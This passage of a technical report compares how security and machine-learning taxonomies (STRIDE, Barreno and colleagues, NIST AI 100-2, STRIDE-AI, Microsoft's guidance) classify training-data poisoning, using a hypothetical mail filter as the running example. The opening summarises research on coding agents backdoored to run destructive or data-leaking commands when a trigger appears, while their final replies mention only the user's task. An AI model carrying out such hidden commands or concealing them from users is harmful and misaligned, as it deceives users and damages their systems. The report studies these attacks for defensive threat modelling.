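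The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. On a set of terminal tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. After Syros and colleagues gave it 12 steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, its score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model also kept its backdoor but recovered less of its lost performance.

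This shows that training a model to do its job better does not necessarily remove a backdoor. It is weaker evidence of what a user's own training would do, because the clean training lasted at most 22 steps and was not designed to remove the backdoor.

The attack's success rate varied widely by harness. The smaller model's attack worked in 97.0% of trials in Claude Code, the harness its training records came from, but in 74.0% in a harness called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. A user could therefore test a model in one harness, see few signs of trouble, and suffer the attack in another.

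At the moment of the attack, however, the model produces unusually good evidence, because its written reasoning acknowledges the trigger before the model issues the command. When the researchers removed these acknowledgements from the poisoned records, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and to zero for the larger one. Anyone who read the reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the attack, but in the example Syros and colleagues give, the agent's final reply mentions only the task the user requested. The researchers caution that even larger models may learn the backdoor without the acknowledgements.

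### Twelve weeks at the mail company

Suppose the mail company keeps user reports for a year and trains a new filter on all of them every Tuesday. On Monday of week 1 (day 1), an attacker sends false reports about a supplier. On Friday of week 12 (day 82), the supplier calls about unpaid invoices.

By then the company has trained on the false reports on days 2, 9, 16 and so on up to day 79, which makes

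(79 − 2) / 7 + 1 = 12

suspect versions. It keeps its logs for 30 days, so on day 82 the oldest entries date from day 53, in week 8. They cover only the last four training runs. The entries showing which accounts sent the false reports expired around day 31, more than seven weeks before anybody looked for them. The reports themselves are still in the store, but each consists only of a message and a label. Whoever sent them can now deny it, which STRIDE would class as repudiation.

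If the company had saved copies of the old filters, it could run the supplier's invoices through each one and find that version 1 blocks them while the version before it doesn't. This works because the company knows which mail to test. If the filter had a backdoor with an unknown trigger, all the versions might look the same.

The first version that misbehaves also shows only the latest date the poison could have arrived. If the false records had no effect until the company added similar clean mail in week 6, the kind of delay seen in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, version 6 would be the first to fail. Investigators who searched only that week's new data would find clean mail and miss the false records added earlier.

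The damage can outlast the false reports. The archive grows from delivered mail, so a filter that blocks the supplier also keeps the supplier's new invoices out of the archive, where they would count as legitimate mail. Users who don't see the invoices can't report the mistake. If the company deleted the false reports in week 10, the next filter might still block the supplier, depending on how many older invoices the archive contains.

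An engineer using STRIDE-per-element could examine every part of this system and find nothing wrong. On day 1 the intake program accepts reports from valid accounts. On day 2 the training set matches its hash. The model file later passes its signature check, and in week 12 the live filter receives a genuine invoice. The problem lies in the path from the first event to the last. The data flow diagram shows this path as arrows without dates, and its single box for the model file represents twelve successive versions.

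The engineer can make up for this by also asking which earlier data each element's present state depends on, and how long the company will be able to trace that data. The mail filter depends on a year of reports, but the company has only 30 days of logs with which to trace them. The engineer can see this mismatch before any attack takes place.

Delay can also change the STRIDE category. The commands that Syros and colleagues tested delete the user's working files (denial of service), leak the commands the user types (information disclosure), or give the attacker remote access (elevation of privilege). An engineer who writes "tampering" next to the training set has recorded how such an attack begins, but the harm occurs later, in a different category and perhaps at a different company. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, deals with this by classifying an attack's insertion,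 activation and impact separately.

### Logic bombs and compromised software

Conventional security has dealt with delayed attacks for decades. A logic bomb is hidden code that does nothing until some condition holds, such as a programmer's name disappearing from the payroll. A timing bomb activates on a set date. Avižienis and colleagues list both among the faults that people plant during development. Attackers have also hidden malicious code in software that many organisations already trusted, as in the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents.

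In two cases of compromised software from late 2026, organisations could use version numbers to identify which machines to examine. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reported a backdoor in version 2.1.313 of an extension for code editors. Cursor, whose marketplace had distributed the release, removed it, and Hall advised organisations to search their systems for the extension. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, identified versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of a Microsoft software package as malicious.

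The mail company can number its twelve filters just as easily, but a thirteenth trained on the same data will learn from the same false reports. When attackers have corrupted only the process that turns source code into a finished program, engineers can rebuild the program from clean source code. In training-data poisoning, the attacker has changed the source material itself, so retraining on it reproduces the defect.

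Datasets and model parameters are also harder to inspect than code. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that people often treat them as black boxes, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that nobody can check parameters entry by entry. The difference is partly one of degree, since a logic bomb in a large program can also be hard to find. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can detect a backdoor that researchers made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. That attack was model poisoning, however, whereas training usually spreads its changes widely.

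An analyst who finds signs of a backdoor in a model may still not know what triggers it, whereas one who finds a logic bomb can usually read in the code what sets it off and what it will do.

Hash checks have a similar weakness outside training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry of agent skills (add-ons for particular tasks) can spread, without failing a hash check, to every agent that installs such entries automatically.

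Updates remove hidden malicious behavior less reliably from models than from ordinary software. Installing a new version of a program normally replaces the old code, including any logic bomb in it. Fine-tuning only adjusts a model's existing parameters, and the backdoor survived it in experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Syros and colleagues.

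## How machine-learning taxonomies classify poisoning

Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems have their own taxonomies, which classify an attack mainly by its effect on the model's outputs. These taxonomies therefore cover a false spam report from a valid account, even though the report breaks no access rule.

### The three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed the scheme that most later ones build on. Their example was an intrusion detection system, which learns to tell normal network traffic from attempted break-ins. They describe every attack on three axes:

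- Influence: a causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the finished model already makes.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input from a broad class. Many attacks lie somewhere in between.
- Security violation: an integrity attack makes the model accept something hostile, while an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

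Training-data poisoning is always causative. The other two axes divide it into four kinds.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept the axes but narrowed the meaning of availability. Under its definitions, an availability attack denies service, usually through false positives, which are legitimate inputs that the model rejects. An integrity attack works through false negatives, which are hostile inputs that the model accepts. If an attacker causes a company's filter to let through so much spam that the company switches it off, that is an availability attack by the 2006 definition, but it looks more like an integrity attack by the 2010 one.

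The 2010 paper illustrates the scheme with a spam filter. In "the spam foretold", an integrity attack, a spammer first sends harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so it learns to accept the spam before it arrives. In "the rogue filter", an availability attack, the attacker sends spam containing words from ordinary mail, and the filter learns to block ordinary mail. Both attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate.

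In this scheme, Barreno and colleagues derive integrity from the goal of keeping attackers away from whatever the classifier protects. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) likewise defines an integrity violation as one that gives the attacker access to the protected service or resource. A spam filter that lets spam through lacks integrity in this sense, whether or not anyone has altered its files.

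One theoretical result applies to all four kinds of poisoning. As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li (1993) considered an attacker with complete control over a share β of the training examples, and a learner that must keep its error rate at or below ε. They proved that, as a rule, such an attacker can defeat any training method once β reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%. An attacker who controlled about 4,800 of the mail company's 100,000 training messages could therefore prevent any general guarantee of 95% accuracy. A particular training method may fail at a much lower percentage, as SpamBayes did when 1% of its training messages were poisoned. The result also concerns the overall error rate, which an attack on a single supplier hardly changes.

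### What later surveys added

The early scheme did not cover attacks that extract secrets, so later researchers added privacy as a third kind of violation. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey that predates Cinà and colleagues', also includes error specificity, which records whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Some writers had also used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for this distinction, and *Wild Patterns* warns of the confusion. The distinction matters when a model can give more than one wrong answer. For example, an attacker may want a model that recognises road signs to classify a stop sign specifically as a speed limit. It doesn't matter for a filter with two verdicts, because each message has only one wrong answer.

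*Wild Patterns* defines an integrity violation as evading detection "without compromising normal system operation". An attack that lets one spam campaign through therefore qualifies only if it does not also disrupt everybody's mail.

Cinà and colleagues kept this definition and added details specific to poisoning. They used them to sort about 45 attacks, nearly all on image models:

- They record what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the inputs that the model should later get wrong. Earlier work had not explicitly mentioned the last of these, but they found it crucial for some attacks. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid out of the inbox, for example, has to know roughly what the bid will say.
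- They record how the victim obtains the model. If an outside firm trains it, the firm itself may be the attacker, and the customer may never see the data it used.
- They mark clean-label attacks, and they distinguish several ways of altering the examples.
- They group attacks by the share of training data poisoned: up to 10%, up to 30%, or more.

The last grouping now looks too coarse. It would put Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, a tiny share of the training data, in the same group as an attack that used 10,000 of the mail company's 100,000 messages.

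Cinà and colleagues classify indiscriminate poisoning as an availability violation, and targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations. This fits their definitions poorly when the victim is a mail filter. If an attacker trains the filter to block one supplier, nothing malicious has evaded detection, and a legitimate sender has lost the service. Under their definitions this looks like an availability violation, but they class it under integrity because the attack is targeted. Their classification suits image recognition better. A model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit is not screening for anything malicious, so asking whether something got past it does not help to classify the mistake.

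One group of researchers left privacy out of their overview because they knew of no poisoning attack that violated it. But the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues cites two studies in which poisoning makes it easier for an attacker to learn facts about the rest of the training data, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's first draft of its taxonomy was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). A new draft replaced it in 2023, and the current edition, AI 100-2 E2025, followed in March 2025. In the current edition, Vassilev and colleagues try to give the field a single vocabulary. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

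The system is either predictive, like a model that sorts mail, or generative, like a chatbot. The stage is either training or deployment. All poisoning happens in the training stage, where an attacker may control part of the data, their labels, the model's parameters or the training code.

An attacker's three main goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. In an integrity violation, the attacker deliberately interferes with a system so that it will "misperform against its intended objectives" and make predictions that suit the attacker. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the system may do.

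Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the inputs it later receives, control of the source code, the ability to send queries, and "label limit". The last is a restriction, because it means the attacker cannot choose the labels. They define control of training data as inserting or modifying examples. They don't mention removal, although an intruder who deleted a supplier's genuine invoices from the mail company's archive could also shift the filter's verdicts. The 1999 STRIDE memo is broader on this point, because its examples of tampering include formatting a disk.

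An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything about the system, including its training data) to black-box (little or nothing), with grey-box in between. A spammer who has only an account at the mail company is close to black-box, while a dishonest employee may be close to white-box.

Each type of attack has an identifier that begins with NISTAML. The table shows where the main forms of poisoning fall.

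| Form of poisoning | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (.013) | Availability | Availability and integrity |
| Targeted poisoning (.024) | Integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Integrity | Integrity and privacy |
| Clean-label poisoning (.012) | Availability and integrity | Not listed |
| Clean-label backdoor (.021) | Integrity | Not listed |
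| Model poisoning | Availability (.011), integrity (.026), supply chain (.051) | Supply chain (.051) |

For predictive systems, the "data poisoning" entry covers only indiscriminate attacks that make a model worse in general. Model poisoning has a different identifier for each of the two attacker goals, but clean-label poisoning has the same identifier for both, so readers can't always tell from the identifier alone what the attacker wanted.

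The generative side probably has no clean-label entries because developers pretrain language models mostly on unlabeled text, and a clean-label attack, which leaves labels intact, doesn't apply to such text. The chapter on generative systems discusses both data poisoning and model poisoning under supply chain attacks, but the index lists only model poisoning there.

The mail filter is a predictive system. If the company replaced it with a language model that read and classified each message, its category would be less clear, because generative models can also do predictive work, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. The company would then have to consult both lists.

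Backdoors fit the scheme poorly for a different reason. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the model's later inputs among the capabilities a backdoor attack requires, but in Hu and colleagues' attack, a company's own file paths served as the trigger. An analyst who ruled out backdoors because outsiders could not reach the model's inputs would miss an attack like this.

### The boundary with conventional security

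Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs an AI system to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. This avoids repeating decades of work on stolen passwords and unpatched servers, but it can split a single incident between two taxonomies.

Suppose an intruder steals a password at the mail company, opens the archive and relabels 500 invoices as spam. Conventional taxonomies such as STRIDE cover the stolen password and the break-in, while the relabelling is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024). If two teams each work with one taxonomy, the team using the conventional one may restore the server and close the case while the filter keeps the parameters it learned from the false labels, and the other team may clean the data but leave the intruder's access in place.

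False reports from valid accounts fall almost entirely under machine-learning categories, so a team that used only conventional categories might not record them.

### Integrity of the data and integrity of the behaviour

In STRIDE, integrity belongs to the data: nobody has changed them without authority. In the NIST taxonomy it belongs to the model's behaviour, and an attacker violates it by making the model work against its purpose. Each can fail without the other:

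- An intruder relabels invoices in the archive, and the filter starts to block them. Both the data and the behaviour have lost their integrity.
- Users with valid accounts send false reports, and the filter blocks the supplier. Only the behaviour has lost its integrity, at least if authority means permission to write.
- An intruder edits one archived message, and no verdict changes. Only the data have lost their integrity.

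The NIST definition requires "deliberate interference" but does not mention permission. It therefore covers dishonest labellers, false reporters, people who plant text in comment sections, and publishers who poison their own datasets. Such cases were awkward to classify under Siva Kumar and colleagues' 2019 taxonomy, which tied integrity to authorised modification. Avoiding this difficulty is the NIST definition's main advantage over the tampering category for classifying poisoning.

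An integrity violation is harder to establish when integrity refers to a spam filter's behaviour rather than to a file. A company can check a file's integrity by comparing two hashes, but to check the filter's behaviour it needs a statement of what the filter is for and the correct verdicts for the mail in question. "Block spam" does not settle whether the filter should block payment reminders that many users dislike. If the company lets its users' reports decide, false reports also change the standard by which it would judge the filter.

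The word "deliberate" creates a second difficulty because it makes classification depend on intent. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so their taxonomy covers a thousand malicious reports but not a thousand careless ones, even if the records are identical. Likewise, a state propaganda article is an attempted integrity violation if a network publishes it to influence chatbots, but not if a newspaper publishes it only for human readers.

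### The mail filter in two schemes

The table applies the definitions to attacks on the mail company. All the entries in the middle column are causative except where noted.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Spam full of ordinary words makes the filter block most mail | Availability, indiscriminate | Availability (.013; also .012, because the labels are correct) |
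| False user reports make it block one supplier | Availability, targeted | Integrity (.024) |
| An employee labels the supplier's invoices as spam | Availability, targeted | Integrity (.024) |
| Harmless messages prepare it to accept a planned spam | Integrity, targeted | Integrity (.024; also .012) |
| An odd phrase lets any message through | Integrity, indiscriminate | Integrity (.023, or .021 with correct labels) |
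| An intruder overwrites the model file | Not causative, since it bypasses the training data | Availability (.011) or integrity (.026), plus a conventional break-in |
| Users carelessly report genuine invoices | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The two schemes classify the supplier case differently. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by the direction of the error. A legitimate message in the spam folder is a false positive, so they explicitly place Nelson and colleagues' attack, which kept a rival's bid out of the inbox, under availability. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how many inputs the attacker wants to affect, so an attack aimed only at a rival's bid would fall under integrity. Two engineers may therefore report the same event differently, one as "an availability attack on the filter" and the other as "an integrity attack on the filter".

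NIST's taxonomy gives the same identifier to false reports from users outside the company and dishonest labelling by its own staff, because it classifies what the attacker can do to the data. Both kinds of attacker can add examples with false labels. The company would still need to record which route was used, because it would investigate an employee differently from a group of user accounts.

The distinction between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning also becomes less clear as the group of affected inputs grows. Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation poisoning, which affects every member of a group, as a targeted attack. The attack on the supplier fits this description. They note that the number of poisoned examples needed for subpopulation poisoning grows in proportion to the size of the group. If the group were all invoices, the filter would be useless to an accounts department,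 and the attack would look much like an availability breakdown. Barreno and colleagues' continuous scale handles such cases better than two separate identifiers do.

### Categories that depend on the attacker's aim

The same thousand false reports about a supplier, resulting in the same filter, could be classified differently depending on the attacker's goal. If a rival sent them to get the supplier's mail blocked, they are targeted poisoning and an integrity violation. If a spammer sent them to make the filter err so often that the company turns it off, they are an attempt at an availability breakdown, even if only one supplier is affected.

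The company may not know whether the training data was corrupted deliberately or by accident. It can examine the records and test the filter on the supplier's mail, but neither reveals a motive. It could instead classify the incident by its effect, but a backdoor has no effect to classify until its trigger appears.

Whether a poisoning attack violates integrity or availability can depend on how the target program learns, as well as on the attacker's aim and the altered data. Barreno and colleagues describe two attacks on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms. In both, the attacker adds irrelevant features to genuinely malicious training samples. One part of Polygraph looked for features that all the malicious samples shared, so it learned to require the irrelevant ones and missed worms that lacked them, which is an integrity violation. Another part combined evidence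 from many features, so it learned to treat the irrelevant ones as suspicious and blocked harmless traffic that contained them, which is an availability violation.

Experts also apply the categories inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues list among availability attacks one on a detector that monitors industrial plants for intrusions and is often retrained on new sensor data. The attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training so that the detector later misses real attacks. But letting attacks through is the older scheme's standard example of an integrity violation, and it also fits the NIST definition.

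These problems matter more after an incident than during system design. Engineers designing a system can consider what false reports could achieve under each goal, without guessing a particular attacker's motive. An investigator who has to enter a single category in a report has a harder choice. The shared clean-label number helps a little, since the investigator can use it to record that the labels were correct without deciding what the attacker wanted.

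### Delay and visibility

None of these taxonomies has an axis for the time between an attack and its effect. The closest are the influence axis and the NIST stage of attack, which record when the attacker acts. Vassilev and colleagues observe that people typically experience the impact of an availability attack at deployment, even if the attacker acted during training, but this does not specify the length of the delay. A backdoor implies some delay because its trigger has to arrive after training, but of two backdoors with the same identifier, one could become active on the day of release and the other three years later.

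Researchers have long known that poisoning can escape notice. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual causative attacks on a continuously trained system may be hard to detect, and in 2010 they added that a failure may carry greater risks if users don't notice it. They did not make either point a category.

Their mathematical model shows why that is difficult. Barreno and colleagues describe poisoning as a game in which the defender chooses a training method, the attacker influences the training data and the later inputs, and a sum then gives the defender's total cost:

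C(x₁, f(x₁), y₁) + C(x₂, f(x₂), y₂) + …

Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's verdict, y is the correct verdict, and C is the cost of that combination. If the game repeats, the costs accumulate. Suppose the mail company receives a million messages a week and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, come from the blocked supplier. A clean filter that is right 95% of the time would misclassify 50 of these, while the poisoned filter misclassifies all 1,000. The attack therefore causes 950 extra errors every week until somebody repairs the filter.

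The sum therefore reflects how long the harm lasts, but calculating it requires knowing every y, and the company does not have correct labels for its incoming mail. In the repeated game, both players also know everything that happened in earlier rounds, which is not true of a company that learns about the missing invoices in week 12.

The taxonomies deal indirectly with how visible poisoning is. One definition of integrity covers it with the phrase "without compromising normal system operation". Cinà and colleagues, comparing ways of altering data, write that attacks with a simple trigger need less computation but may be easier to spot than attacks in which a program optimises each change. Vassilev and colleagues write that standard measures of performance usually reveal availability poisoning, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against".

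An attack's goal is therefore a rough but unreliable guide to how visible the attack will be. Availability attacks are generally easier to notice than integrity attacks, but a weak indiscriminate attack can stay within a test's margin of error, and a single phone call can reveal a targeted attack on one supplier.

### From categories to priorities

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) criticises the NIST taxonomy for leaving system owners to decide which attacks to worry about, and offers a method that ranks the risks. A table links each type of attack to the conditions it requires and the properties it harms: integrity, availability or privacy. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system, and a program combines the answers with the table and success rates from published experiments.

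The questionnaire covers some of what the NIST categories omit. The owner fills it in for one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. At the mail company, the false reporter and the dishonest labeller could therefore get different risk scores despite sharing an identifier. The owner also states whether the company keeps evaluating the model after release, which can affect whether anyone would notice an attack. Shapira and colleagues treat this continued evaluation as one of the conditions that make an attack more or less feasible.

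The owner also rates how much each kind of violation would matter. The example question for integrity is about wrong outputs on specific inputs, and the one for availability is about inputs that make the model consume more resources. By this wording, blocking a supplier is an integrity problem, as it is in the NIST taxonomy but not in Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy. The researchers tested the method on six systems, including one for email security, and report that its results agreed closely with experts' analyses. This is evidence that the method reproduces expert judgement, but it doesn't show that the highest-ranked attacks are the ones that will occur.

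### The draft of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, NIST published SP 2400-102 E2026, a draft successor to its taxonomy, and invited comments until 18 December. According to the announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, and includes a new index of attacks on them. The announcement also uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the 2025 edition used AI.

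Vassilev and colleagues still list data poisoning among the draft's keywords, and the main dimensions in their abstract are the same as before: the type of learning method, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions a dimension for delayed effects or a change in how poisoning is classified.

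## How security frameworks have been extended to training data

Security engineers usually have a method for reviewing ordinary software before they have to protect a training set, and they have addressed poisoning in four ways. They can keep STRIDE unchanged and classify poisoning as tampering, redefine STRIDE's security properties for machine learning, add questions to their usual review, or consult a separate catalogue of attacks on AI.

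A single attack on the mail filter is enough to compare the frameworks. In week 1, a spammer whose messages keep landing in the spam folder opens 40 accounts with the company, sends spam to them, and presses the report button 1,000 times to say that the filter caught these messages wrongly. The next training run teaches the filter to trust this sender. The spammer waits until week 7 to send fake invoices, which reach everybody's inbox. The accounts are valid, the reports arrive unaltered, and the filter passes its weekly test.

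### STRIDE without changes

*Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, applies STRIDE to Husky AI, a program that decides whether a picture shows a husky. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool listed 96 possible threats based on a diagram of the system, and the blogger then worked through the main assets by hand. The post classifies changing stored images to affect training as tampering, along with uploading many mislabeled images. Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads, so the blogger included the upload threat only for completeness and recorded no mitigation.

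That entry describes the spammer's false reports almost exactly. But the idea for it probably did not come from the tampering category, because a person who uploads a new picture does not change any existing data. The post also links to Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers poisoning by ordinary users.

An Embrace The Red post found most attacks on machine learning easy to map to STRIDE. The exception was perturbation, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model. The main text classifies this as spoofing, but the appendix lists an example under tampering. If one analyst can classify the same attack in different ways, threat lists from different companies will be hard to compare.

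In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), Jaal and Bahsi modelled a larger example, a healthcare system that collects patients' blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings and uses a model to support medical decisions. Earlier diagrams had often shown a model as a single external entity, which ruled out tampering because STRIDE does not apply tampering to external entities. Jaal and Bahsi instead drew separate processes for preparing data, training, tuning and monitoring, and a data store for finished models. They also drew a trust boundary between data preparation and training, because different teams may run the two and attackers are particularly interested in labelled data.

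Jaal and Bahsi include data poisoning twice in the selection of threats they print. It can affect the flow that carries training data, through spoofing or interception, and the process that prepares the data, through malware, software vulnerabilities or stolen privileges. These are all ways of breaking in, and a member of staff who deliberately entered wrong diagnoses would need none of them. Two of the four experts who reviewed the results raised insiders or rogue employees, and another raised backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi answered that they had left out these threats because the threats were not specific to machine learning, but conceded that insider threats to the machine-learning assets deserved another look.

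An analyst at the mail company using plain STRIDE would examine the flow of reports from users to the intake program. The standard tampering threat to a flow is that somebody alters the data on the way, so the analyst would record that threat, note that the connection is encrypted, and close the entry. An analyst who had read about poisoning might add "users submit false reports". STRIDE lists only spoofing and repudiation for the users themselves. Repudiation is useful here because it leads the analyst to ask whether the company could later prove who sent a report.

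None of the six categories leads the analyst to ask about unnoticed errors or the six weeks before the fake invoices arrive. A good diagram can help with unnoticed errors. Jaal and Bahsi's monitoring process regularly checks the model's accuracy, so an analyst has to consider how that check could fail. However, the check's reference labels come from the same process that prepares the training data, so false labels could enter both the check and the training data.

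### STRIDE-AI's redefined properties

Each of the six STRIDE threats violates a security property defined for ordinary software. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps the threats but redefines the properties for machine learning.

| Property | Threat | Definition for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | One can verify that the model generated the output it delivered |
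| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or generated during the model's life cycle |
| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated an output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model exposes only its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model computes useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise |
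| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs |

Two of these definitions change how an analyst would treat poisoning. Integrity now explicitly covers added data, which Microsoft's 2005 definition of tampering did not mention. Availability depends on the quality of the outputs, so it covers indiscriminate poisoning. The spammer's attack doesn't violate availability, because the filter's output is still useful for nearly all mail. Whether it violates integrity again depends on whether a user with a valid account counts as authorised.

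The method starts from assets. For each one, the analyst looks up how it can fail, which properties would prevent the failure, and which threats correspond to those properties. The analyst then draws a threat tree and removes the branches that existing protections block.

Mauri and Damiani demonstrate this on a renewable energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Sensors at the power stations send readings to data loggers, small cards that sign each reading. The company adds labels on its own platform and streams the labelled data to a second platform for training.

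This stream falls under labelled data. Labelled data fail if someone deletes enough items, adds enough spurious ones or changes enough labels. The matching properties are authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. Spoofing here means an attacker impersonates one of the two platforms to the other.

The tampering tree has two branches. In one, the attacker injects data that did not come from the energy company. The loggers' signatures block this, so the analyst can delete the branch. In the other, the attacker flips the labels on genuine data. This branch stays because the company adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings. The analyst learns from the tree that the signatures do not protect the labels, which the word "tampering" alone would not have shown.

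The same tree works less well for the mail filter. The company accepts reports only from logged-in users, so the analyst can delete the branch for data from elsewhere. Each report already includes the user's label when it arrives, and a signature over the whole report would prevent anyone from flipping that label later. With that signature, the analyst can delete the second branch too, but the spammer's 1,000 reports still enter the training set. The two branches cover where a record came from and whether somebody changed it, but these records are false even though they come unchanged from real users.

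An analyst would do better to go back to the list of failures, since labelled data can fail through spurious items whoever supplied them. Whether a false report counts as tampering could also depend on which table the analyst uses and on whether a fresh report is "raw" or "labelled". Among the attacks on raw data, Mauri and Damiani mention companies that publish biased data in the hope that competitors will train on it, which resembles the spammer's attack more closely than a break-in does. Yet they do not assign integrity to raw data in their general table, so tampering is missing from the threats there, although they do assign it in the energy example.

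STRIDE-AI does draw attention to silent errors. One of its assets is a set of held-out test cases, chosen for their importance to the business and used to test the model in production. These are needed because a model's overall accuracy can stay good while its performance on specific inputs becomes unacceptable. The mail company could build such a set using messages from its important suppliers and known spammers. The set would expose the attack if it included this spammer's messages with correct labels.

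The entry on the model's outputs is less helpful, because the failure it describes is high entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a verdict is. If the filter gives a probability p that a message is legitimate, the entropy in bits is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when a filter assigns a probability of 50%, and falls to about 0.08 bits at 99%. A well-poisoned filter could assign a 99% probability that the fake invoices are legitimate. Anyone monitoring entropy would then take the low value as a sign that the model was working unusually well.

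The method includes little about delayed effects. Its life cycle ends with a maintenance stage, in which the company monitors the model and retrains it when needed, but no step covers the time between a bad record entering the data and its effect appearing.

Jaal and Bahsi criticise a later version of the method, which adds failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering. They consider it complex for security staff who don't know safety engineering. They also object that it uses a non-standard data flow diagram and doesn't clearly link the diagram to the threats. The objection about the diagram matters for the mail filter, where the company's diagram has an arrow showing the path of the false reports. An analyst who starts from a list of assets may never look at that arrow.

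### Microsoft's review questions

In November 2019 Microsoft published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which supplements its usual threat modelling with questions about machine learning. The guidance is meant to let security engineers and data scientists discuss the risks without having to learn each other's jobs. It described data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because developers lacked standard ways to detect it and many relied on unvetted public data.

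They start from the assumption that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its provider. When the team discusses trust boundaries, it therefore doesn't have to establish that an intruder could reach the training set, and can go straight to what it would notice and how it would recover. The table paraphrases the questions that matter most for the spammer's attack and gives the mail company's answers.

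| Question | The mail company's answer |
|---|---|
| Do you train on input from users, and how do you validate it? | Yes. A program checks the account and the format of the report |
| How would you know if someone had poisoned your data? | We might notice a jump in the number of reports |
| How do you handle well-formed but biased data, such as data from trolls? | We train on it |
| If outputs were wrong but caused no errors, how would you know? | Users might complain |
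| If you found a problem, could you trace it to the point where it entered the dataset? | Only if it entered in the past 30 days |
| Could you return to an earlier version of the model? | No, we keep only the current one |

The questions work whether or not the spammer was authorised to send reports, so the analyst can skip that dispute. The analyst writes down a list of gaps instead of a category. The gap in tracing is serious for this attack because the log entries showing which accounts sent the false reports have already expired by week 7.

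The question about wrong outputs that cause no errors is the most direct treatment of silent failure in any of these methods. However, a team can honestly answer "users might complain," and the guidance contains no standard for judging whether that is good enough. It also has no question about how soon the company would find out. After the question about tracing, Marshall and colleagues ask whether being unable to trace the problem would matter, and leave the team to decide. A company under pressure to release its product can therefore answer every question without changing anything.

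The guidance also describes individual attacks, but an analyst who uses those descriptions to choose a category may choose the wrong one. Its introductory examples for training data include forcing harmless email into the spam folder and getting something malicious past detection. The same examples reappear under attacks on a finished model, where the attacker manipulates only the input. Its example of targeted poisoning is an attacker who submits legitimate anti-virus software as malware so that customers' systems will block it. Like the spammer, that attacker sends false information through an ordinary channel.

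Marshall and colleagues compare each attack to a conventional security threat. They compare targeted poisoning to a compromised computer that an intruder uses to stay on the network, and indiscriminate poisoning to denial of service by an authenticated user. They don't compare either to tampering. The comparison with a persistent intruder fits the spammer's attack, because the false reports stay in the data and affect each new filter.

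### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, which published Biba's report, also runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques in the October release for attacking company networks and the systems on them. ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI, groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's purposes, such as gaining access or evading detection.

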